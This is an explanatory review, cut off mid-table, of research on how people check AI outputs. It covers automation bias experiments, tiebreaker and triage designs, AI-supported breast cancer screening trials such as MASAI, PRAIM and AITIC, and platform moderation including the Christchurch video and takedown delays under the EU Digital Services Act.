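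In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants kept the AI's wrong rating when they were asked to confirm or change it. Another 67 chose "medium", which counted as inaccurate because the testimony pointed clearly one way. Wrong advice mostly left people unsure, which can also undermine a check that depends on someone objecting firmly.

Differences in screen design may explain why people judging the criminal cases abandoned their first judgments while the veterinary radiologists kept theirs. In the X-ray study, a radiologist's diagnosis stood unless the radiologist changed it. In the criminal cases, participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so to keep an earlier judgment they had to select it again. Agudo and colleagues copied this layout from real systems, in particular RisCanvi, which officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Those officials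 reportedly disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time.

### Heart traces and knee scans

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing the AI's answer first made doctors more accurate. It reports two studies with simulated AI advice. In one, 12 radiologists each read 240 knee MRI scans, with advice that was right 80% of the time. They saw the AI's answer before giving their own for half of the scans, and after for the other half. Half of the scans in each set also came with an explanation, a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI.

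In the other study, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Of these readers, 23 saw the AI's answer first and 21 made their own judgment first.

| Task and readers | Explanation | Person judged first | AI shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less expert | No | 84% | 81% |
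| Knee scans, more expert | No | 85% | 85% |
| Knee scans, less expert | Yes | 73% | 83% |
| Knee scans, more expert | Yes | 80% | 86% |
| ECGs, less expert | No | 63% | 83% |
| ECGs, more expert | No | 68% | 82% |

The order made a statistically significant difference in both studies, but the knee study supports showing the AI's advice first less strongly than its headline result suggests. Without explanations, radiologists who judged first did as well as those who saw the AI's advice first, or slightly better. The whole advantage of seeing the advice first comes from the scans with explanations, where radiologists who judged first did unusually badly. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that explanations made advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

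Simply copying the AI cannot explain the ECG result. Readers who saw the AI's answer first scored 82% to 83%, well above the AI's own 70%, so they must have corrected at least 40% of its mistakes. Cabitza and colleagues conjecture that people who have already committed to a diagnosis defend it, while people who start with someone else's diagnosis feel free to examine it, but the study did not measure how readers reasoned.

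The comparison also can't show whether the AI-first group happened to contain better readers, because only the judge-first group gave unaided answers. Such a difference could matter, since less expert readers scored 45% without help and more expert readers scored 66%.

### Why the order matters in some experiments and not others

Part of the disagreement comes from which cases the researchers counted. Agudo and colleagues designed their experiments around the AI's mistakes, where seeing its answer early can only mislead. In their first experiment, two cases came with correct advice, and 63.2% of the AI-first group judged both accurately, compared with 35.1% of people who had not yet seen the advice. This difference disappeared in the second experiment. Raising the share of wrong advice in an experiment will make judging first look better, even if participants behave exactly as before.

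AI accuracy alone cannot explain why showing the AI's output first helped more in some studies than in others. The X-ray system was the most accurate, at 94%, yet showing its output first raised accuracy by only about one point. The ECG system was right 70% of the time, and showing its output first raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points. One reason may be that most possible findings in the X-ray study were obviously absent, which left little room for either order to help.

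Cabitza and colleagues attribute their result partly to their participants' expertise, because earlier experiments had mostly used members of the public. But the veterinary radiologists were also experts and gained almost nothing. Familiarity with automated aids may matter more, since ECG machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis.

Another possible explanation is that the first five ECG cases all came with correct advice, which may have taught readers to trust it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this kind of effect in a different task. They had 2,784 online workers check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no clear difference to how well they checked the next seven.

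When people judge before seeing the AI's answer, they always produce an independent judgment, whatever the effect on their final accuracy. An organisation needs these judgments to find out how often its AI is wrong or whether its staff are losing skill. For this reason, Cabitza and colleagues still recommend that people judge first when an organisation introduces a system, and at regular intervals after that, even though the readers in their own study did better when the AI went first.

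### The effort of disagreeing

Beck and colleagues also tested what happens when objecting takes more work. Half of their participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to find and type in the right one.

People who had to supply the right figure objected less often and let more errors through, which Beck and colleagues describe as reduced engagement. But they also objected to fewer correct figures, so accuracy was similar, at 68% with the extra task and 66% without it. A fuller statistical analysis found no reliable difference.

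The extra task made the check worse if a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary correction, as it usually does in oversight. Measuring accuracy alone would not show this. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag problems and another fix them. The same reasoning applies to a form that asks for a written justification only when the reviewer overrules the AI.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small or because lack of effort was not what limited accuracy. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. People who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey.

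### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

Agudo and colleagues concluded that AI errors can lead a person to abandon even a judgment that was right at first, and suggested that someone else should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied such an arrangement, which they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. This arrangement resembles the ETS design for marking GRE essays.

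For a yes-or-no question, the result is the same as a majority vote between two people and an AI, but the second person only has to work on disputed cases. If each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

p × q + p × (1 − q) × p + (1 − p) × q × p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the tiebreaker sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the tiebreaker sides with the AI.

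Suppose that people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. The three terms are then 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, which add up to an accuracy of 82.6%, 2.6 percentage points higher than the AI's alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), so 100 cases need 138 human judgments. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the method beats the AI alone only if people are right more than two-thirds of the time.

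Berger and colleagues compared the tiebreaker method with ordinary AI advice in 10 existing datasets of over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tiebreaker method was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

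The gain comes from how each arrangement handles disagreement. People who received correct AI advice that contradicted their own view adopted it 34% of the time. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers did worse: they rejected its answer 47% of the time, while advised people who disagreed with it kept their own correct view 80% of the time.

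The method performed better because, across the datasets, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21% of cases, while the reverse was true in about 13%. In 1,000 cases, the 340 disagreements would work out roughly as follows.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (210 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (130 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advised person | 71 | 104 | 175 |
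| A tiebreaker | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| The AI, every time | 210 | 0 | 210 |

The tiebreaker gets 35 more of the 1,000 cases right than the advised person, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. Berger and colleagues estimated a similar difference, 4.45 percentage points, with a fuller statistical model.

The last row is less encouraging. On these rough averages, a tiebreaker settles disagreements no better than always following the AI, so outperforming people with AI advice does not necessarily mean outperforming the AI. Results vary widely between datasets, though, and in those where people with AI advice already beat the AI, the tiebreaker method beat it by more.

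The method is also poorly suited to catching the AI's mistakes. Compared with an advised person, the tiebreaker accepts 78 more correct AI answers and 43 more wrong ones. The advised person is therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong AI answer is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Where the harm is severe and irreversible, it may be better to treat any disagreement as a reason to stop (the "either can object" rule) than to break the tie.

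The tiebreakers' 47% also suggests that people and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong. The formula assumes that a tiebreaker is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is. In the data, tiebreakers were right far less often when the AI was wrong, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. The formula therefore overstates the benefit. With the same accuracies of 70% and 80%, people who responded to advice at the rates Berger and colleagues found would be right 75.4% of the time, about seven points below the tiebreaker method's 82.6%. The gap in the real data was smaller.

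### What the tiebreaker costs, and who should do it

The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% of cases for book reviews and in 49% for hotel reviews that might be fake. A hospital might accept the extra work of having a second person review that many difficult scans. Waiting for a second person on a third of the requests would be impractical for a developer whose coding agent asks for permission hundreds of times a day.

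Berger and colleagues compared one person who had AI advice with a method that uses up to two people, so some of the gain may come from the extra person's opinion and not from keeping the opinions separate. Having a second person with AI advice review the disputed cases would help distinguish the two effects.

Berger and colleagues reanalyzed answers that people had already given without AI help, and calculated what would have happened if any two of those people had served as first judge and tiebreaker. The 4.45 points therefore don't reflect how people might change their behavior in a working system. The tiebreaker might know that a case was disputed and take more care over it, while the first person might take less care, knowing that an AI and perhaps a colleague would also look.

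The tiebreaker's skill matters more than the first person's. In the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The method beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the tiebreaker came from the top third, depending on the first person's skill, but did slightly worse than advice when the tiebreaker came from the bottom third. An organisation with few experts would therefore do better to have them settle disputed cases than judge every case first.

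The tiebreaker method works poorly when people have little ability of their own. In the hotel review task, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time. The formula gives about 69% for that combination, far below the AI alone. The method clearly lost three comparisons, all on this task and all against AI aids that included explanations or information about the AI's accuracy. It won 11 of the other 13 comparisons with such aids.

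### Letting the AI settle the confident cases

The tiebreaker method requires at least one person to judge every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked which cases need a person. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. They saw each statement alongside an estimate, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the probability that it was true.

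The researchers had *calibrated* the AI's estimates, so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. If the estimate is *x*, following it is therefore right with a probability equal to the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The AI should decide alone wherever this probability is higher than *V(x)*, the share of people who answer correctly after seeing the estimate, and a person should decide wherever *V(x)* is higher.

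When the AI's estimate was 57%, for example, people were right about 64% of the time, so asking them was worthwhile. When it was 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done better to follow the AI. The best cut-offs were 33% and 69%, with people judging only the statements whose estimates fell in between.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
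| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

In a second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five arrangements on new participants, including all those in the table except the AI alone. The results were within 1.6 points of the predictions, and the last two arrangements were statistically indistinguishable. If people see only the cases on which the AI is unsure, seeing its estimate as well hardly matters, because an estimate near 50% gives them little to anchor on.

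Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether combining each person's own estimate with the AI's in the best possible way would improve on letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about. The gain was negligible. People had useful information, but mostly about the uncertain cases, which they were already judging. They were also overconfident. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certain to be true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true.

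This result does not rule out the tiebreaker method, because it concerns one person's opinion and the tiebreaker method adds a second person's. With accuracies of 67.3% for people and 73.3% for the AI, Berger and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of about 78%, which is higher than any in the table. The true accuracy would be lower because some statements are hard for everyone. The method would take about 1.4 human judgments per statement. Agarwal and colleagues did not test it.

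Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about is a form of pre-screening, so a false statement that it confidently rates as true never reaches a person. Calibration limits how often this happens on average, but only while new statements resemble those used for calibration. Someone who learned which false statements the AI confidently rates as true could get them past the check every time.

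People have less to add when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues used their participants' data to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The reasons to keep a person involved would then be accountability and guarding against rare but very harmful errors, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

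## Breast screening with AI before and after the radiologist

Breast screening programmes have tested AI in screening hundreds of thousands of women. Some use it to sort scans before a radiologist reads them, and others use it to raise an alert after a radiologist has called a scan normal. These programmes provide evidence on both orders from outside the laboratory.

### Two radiologists for every scan

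A screening mammogram is a set of breast X-rays, usually of a woman with no symptoms. European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany the two work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the mammogram with a head radiologist and decide whether to *recall* the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound.

Either reader can send a scan for discussion, and the discussion then filters out most of these cases. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), of every 1,000 women screened, about 118 had their scans discussed, 42 were recalled and 6 had cancer.

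The second reader finds few extra cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate of 0.44 more per 1,000 women than with one reader, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries lack the radiologists to keep reading every mammogram twice. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%.

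The two judgments in double reading are not always independent. In Skåne, the Swedish region that hosted the largest trial of AI in screening, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision.

### Where AI can enter

AI can sort scans by risk before anyone reads them, so that the score determines how many radiologists look at each one. It can also mark suspicious areas while a radiologist reads, or replace one of the two readers. Finally, it can raise an alert after a radiologist calls a scan normal, if it rates that scan as highly suspicious.

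Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI has worked about as well as double reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that Eisemann and colleagues summarise, one radiologist and an AI system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. In a Danish simulation on more than 249,000 past scans, described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), detection held steady when AI replaced the first radiologist but fell slightly when it replaced the second. This is probably because the second readers were better. Timing can't explain the difference, because the two radiologists had read the scans independently.

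Some programmes combine these uses. Vejborg (2026) describes the routine in Denmark's Capital Region, where AI acts as the first reader for low-risk scans and one radiologist as the second. Two radiologists read all other scans, with AI assistance. If the AI and the radiologist disagree about a low-risk scan, a radiologist makes the final decision.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The analysis covers 105,915 of them.

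In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists saw the score before they began. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but hid the marks until the radiologist had read the scan.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The raw counts of interval cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

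| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

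Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They probably saved less than 44% of their time, because the readings they skipped were mostly second readings of low-risk scans, which tend to be quick.

The radiologists also often overruled the AI. Their instructions were to recall any woman whose scan fell in about the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of this group.

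### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. MASAI also counted cancers that appeared within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These are the most important cancers not to miss at screening, because they tend to be more aggressive or advanced when found.

Some interval cancers grow after the scan and others do not show up on it, so not all of them are readers' mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 31% of the cases. Even a flawless reader would therefore leave most interval cancers undetected, which limits how far any change in reading can lower the interval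 cancer rate.

MASAI's main aim was to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Here the margin was a 20% rise in interval cancers, or about 19 extra cases in the AI group. The AI group's rate was 12% lower than the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI arrangement passed because the whole interval was below the 20% margin.

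The same interval includes zero, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% reduction cited in news reports could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for higher *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening caught, is stronger but harder to interpret. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

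Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and AI led to their earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and diagnosing them would be *overdiagnosis*. Both raise measured sensitivity. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and the least dangerous kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase. Results from the next screening round should help show how many of the extra cancers belong to each group.

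The control group may also have been a weaker comparison than it would have been elsewhere, because in Skåne the second radiologist can see the first one's decision. If that weakens the second reading, as experiments on anchoring suggest, Skåne's double reading catches fewer cancers than independent double reading would. The trial also used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

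### Sorting and marking in one trial

MASAI changed several things at once. Compared with the control group, most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two, every radiologist saw a risk score first, and some saw marks afterwards. Radiologists were also told to recall the riskiest group. The trial shows that these changes worked as a package, but it cannot isolate the effect of any one of them, including the order in which the AI and the radiologist judged the scans.

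Removing a reader should, if anything, reduce the number of cancers found, so the scores and marks must have more than made up for the loss. The trial cannot separate the effect of the score, which the radiologist saw before reading, from that of the marks, which appeared afterwards.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score first, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and miss fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk. They were trying to use automation bias to make readings more accurate. The score was very informative. In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 scans that scored 10, one in 212 that scored 8 or 9, and about one in 5,000 that scored 7 or less.

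A radiologist who expects to find nothing may look less carefully, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. Lång and colleagues saw no harmful bias because the false-alarm rate stayed the same. But less careful reading would show up as missed cancers among low-scoring scans, which the false-alarm rate doesn't measure.

Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (the headline reverses the interval-cancer result), that the researchers are running Transpara on the control group's scans. They can then compare how radiologists performed on low-risk scans with and without knowing the score. This would come closer to measuring the effect of the early score, although the number of readers would still differ between the groups.

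### Alerts after a normal reading

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, used AI both before and after the radiologist's judgment. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. An AI system made by the company Vara tagged the least suspicious scans as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious scans, it used what Vara calls a *safety net*. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If the radiologist called it normal, an alert outlined the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

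At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 women. Among them, the alerts worked out as follows.

| Stage | Number of scans |
|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

The 204 cancers were 12% of those found in the AI group. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a high yield for scans that a radiologist had just called normal. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women in the AI group.

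Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may slightly overstate the case, since it takes only one radiologist's suspicion to start a discussion, and the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same scans.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts, just over half. In laboratory experiments, people who judge first often stick with their own answer. That may explain some of these rejections, though others were surely correct. Only two or three years of follow-up can show how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

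AI tagged 59% of scans in the AI group as normal, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference would exist without the tag, because clearly normal scans are easier to read.

Comparing how radiologists in the two groups handled tagged scans can help show whether the tag also made them less careful. The AI scored the control group's scans too, but the radiologists in that group read them without the AI software.

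| Scans that AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in these scans instead of 20. Less careful reading could explain the gap, but the other rows don't fit that explanation, since radiologists sent just as many of these scans for discussion. The numbers are also so small that chance could explain much of the gap.

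Even if the normal tag led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts led them to find 204. The tag saves time but cannot help radiologists find a cancer. An alert shown after the radiologist has read a scan as normal takes time (a median of 99 seconds per scan in PRAIM), but it can help them find a cancer they missed, and it leaves their first judgment independent.

This comparison favours putting AI after the radiologist when the aim is to catch more cancers, but it does not isolate the effect of timing. The tag and the alert came from different AI models and applied to different scans, with the tag on 59% of them and the alert on 1.5%. A trial that isolated timing would use the same warning for all radiologists, randomly assigning some to see it before reading the scan and others afterwards.

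### Radiologists who chose their own group

PRAIM's comparison between its two groups is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists decided, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some used it to get quickly through the scans tagged normal, then switched for the rest to their usual software, which had features that helped with difficult scans, such as zooming in on all four images at once. As a result, the control group received more than its share of suspicious scans.

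The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis. They gave more weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal. After this adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it. Recall rates were about the same.

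Before the adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on the statistical correction. The correction goes in the expected direction, and a check with a dummy intervention found almost no remaining bias. But the correction cannot rule out effects from differences that nobody recorded, and some of the researchers work for Vara. The count of 204 cancers is more reliable because it does not depend on the control group.

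### When the AI is wrong

MASAI and PRAIM measured average results, which can improve even if AI makes radiologists worse at finding the cancers the AI misses. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues described earlier, gave early evidence of this risk. Radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, almost as large a drop as among beginners. Beginners were the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a scan as more suspicious than it was.

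That experiment had no readings without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging reported. Without them, it is impossible to say how much of the drop came from the wrong suggestions and how much from harder scans.

A July 2026 study filled this gap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 cases without AI and then with it six weeks later. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these scans slightly less often and for less time.

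False marks did not harm readers' accuracy in this way. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, readers were right more often with AI than without it (39% against 21%). They could inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but they had nothing to check when the AI failed to mark a cancer. The study was a small pilot, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, far more than it should miss in practice.

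This can fit with MASAI's higher sensitivity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI marks nine of every ten cancers that a radiologist could see. If sensitivity drops by 32 percentage points for the unmarked tenth, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points, and a gain of about 3.6 points for the marked cancers makes up for it. Overall sensitivity would then not fall, even though the AI made detection worse for women whose cancers it didn't mark.

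MASAI contains one possible sign of such a group. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers overall than those in the control group, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference in lobular cancers could easily be due to chance.

An alert that appears only after the radiologist has read a mammogram as normal should largely avoid this problem, because its absence cannot influence a judgment already made. That protection weakens if radiologists come to rely on the alert and read less carefully, which PRAIM did not test.

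### Scans that no person reads

In MASAI's interim analysis, scans that scored 7 or less made up 76% of the total but contained only 6 of the 244 cancers that screening found. A programme could save a lot of work by letting AI clear such scans alone. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal in PRAIM, readings would have fallen by 57% and the advantage in cancer detection would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

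OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes AITIC, a trial in which a Spanish team tested this arrangement. The team published its results in March 2026. Scans from 31,301 women each went through two procedures. In one, two radiologists read the scan without AI. In the other, Transpara cleared scans that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

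The AI procedure cut readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%. This exceeded the trial's 5% margin, so the procedure failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

The AI procedure found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 24 that standard reading found. Transpara cleared 11 of those 24 without any person looking, and radiologists reading with AI support missed the other 13. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a post by Transpara's maker, compares the 54 with only the 11, but the 13 belong in the comparison too.

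The 11 cancers were mostly subtle, and ScreenPoint Medical notes that 91% of them were spotted by only one of the two standard readers. Nine were on scans made by *tomosynthesis*, which builds a layered image of the breast from several angles. The miss rate was roughly one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans and one per 5,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to MASAI's, although it is based on only two cancers. A programme that relied on evidence from ordinary mammograms could therefore have a much higher miss rate than it expected when clearing tomosynthesis scans.

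AITIC revealed these misses only because two radiologists also read every scan. In routine use, the 11 women would have received normal results, and the programme's statistics would have looked excellent, because detection and recall rates do not show cancers in scans that nobody read. The trial also could not measure the effect on interval cancers, because standard reading caught the 11 cancers before they could become interval cancers.

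When AI alone clears scans, it does so without some of the information radiologists have. Among women in MASAI's interim analysis whose scans scored 9 or less, 114 of 440 recalls happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. Vejborg points out that radiologists can compare a scan with earlier ones, while the Danish AI system cannot. A programme without human readers would need another way to pick up such cases.

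With newer software, AI may clear fewer visible cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a later version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI and AITIC. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers.

As of March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical said that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covered using Transpara without a radiologist. Gommers told ecancer that MASAI does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

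If regulators did allow it, sampled review would be a weak safeguard because misses are this rare. Suppose a programme clears 20,000 scans and radiologists read a random 1,000 of them. At one visible cancer per 5,000 scans, they would most likely find none. They would have to read about 50,000 cleared scans to expect ten. The alternative is to audit cleared scans later against a cancer registry, which can take two years or more. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months, so by the time an audit revealed a fault, the programme might already be using different software.

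## Social media posts removed after publication

On most social media platforms, a post goes live as soon as its author uploads it, and human reviewers check it later, if at all. Waiting a day for a second reader to check a breast scan does little harm, but a post may reach most of its audience in that time.

### From upload to appeal

The first check happens during the upload. The platform computes a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of the image or video, and compares it with the hashes of material it has already banned. If it finds a match, the platform can refuse the upload. Hashes made for this purpose still match after small changes such as resizing, but a heavily edited copy can escape detection.

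An AI classifier can also score how likely the post is to break a rule, either during the upload or later, when the post starts to spread. The platform can automatically block or remove a post with a very high score. If the score is less certain, the post usually goes to a human reviewer but stays up in the meantime (asynchronous escalation).

Matching and scoring are the only steps that normally act before anyone sees the post. The next step, a user report, requires someone to see the post and complain about it, which can take a fair amount of effort. In its form for reporting illegal content in Germany, reproduced in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), Facebook suggests that users may want to consult a lawyer first, then asks which provision of German law the post violates.

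Reports go into a queue, and a reviewer decides whether to leave the post up, restrict it or remove it, either everywhere or only in countries where it is illegal. The author can then appeal. A successful appeal restores the post, but often after its audience has lost interest.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. According to the company's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the 17-minute broadcast had fewer than 200 views while live, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of a call from the police, after about 4,000 views, but by then at least one viewer had copied it and posted a link to the copy on the forum 8chan.

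Matching could not have stopped the broadcast, because there was no earlier copy of the footage to compare it with. The classifier missed it because Facebook had few examples of such footage for training. A more sensitive classifier might also have flagged thousands of video game streams, and reviewers could then have missed the real emergencies among the flagged videos.

User reports failed because of how Facebook prioritized them. Facebook gave priority to reports about videos that were still live, but once a broadcast had ended, it prioritized only reports of suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose a different category, so the report went through ordinary procedures.

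Matching was very effective once Facebook had the original video. The company hashed the video so its systems could block similar copies, and it shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through an industry database, according to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* (2019). In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they appeared.

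Matching at upload therefore stopped about 80% of the copies that Facebook found. The true catch rate was lower, since this figure excludes copies that Facebook never found. Some people edited the video to defeat the matching, while others defeated it by accident when they filmed a television or recorded their screen. In response, Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which often survives changes to the picture.

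Some people suggested a short delay on live broadcasts, like the one television stations use. Rosen objected that Facebook carried millions of broadcasts a day, far too many for a delay to help, and that it would also slow down users' reports and any call to the emergency services. The first objection is strong, because a delay only helps if someone uses the time to check, and nothing had marked this broadcast as worth checking. Some software tools hold back new packages for days by default, but live broadcasts can't be delayed that long.

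### How long illegal posts stay up

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) uses these records to measure how long posts had been online before five platforms removed them. It covers about 513,000 decisions from 2024 in which the platform gave illegality as its reason.

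They summarised each platform's delays with a *survival curve*, which gives the share of these posts still online *t* days after publication:

exp(−t/τ)

τ is the average delay in days. The curve assumes that a post has the same chance of coming down each day, however long it has been up. For Facebook, where τ is about 31, that chance is roughly 3%, and 37% of posts are still online after 31 days.

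| Platform | Decisions | Average delay (τ) | Still up after 7 days | Still up after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 31% | 1% |
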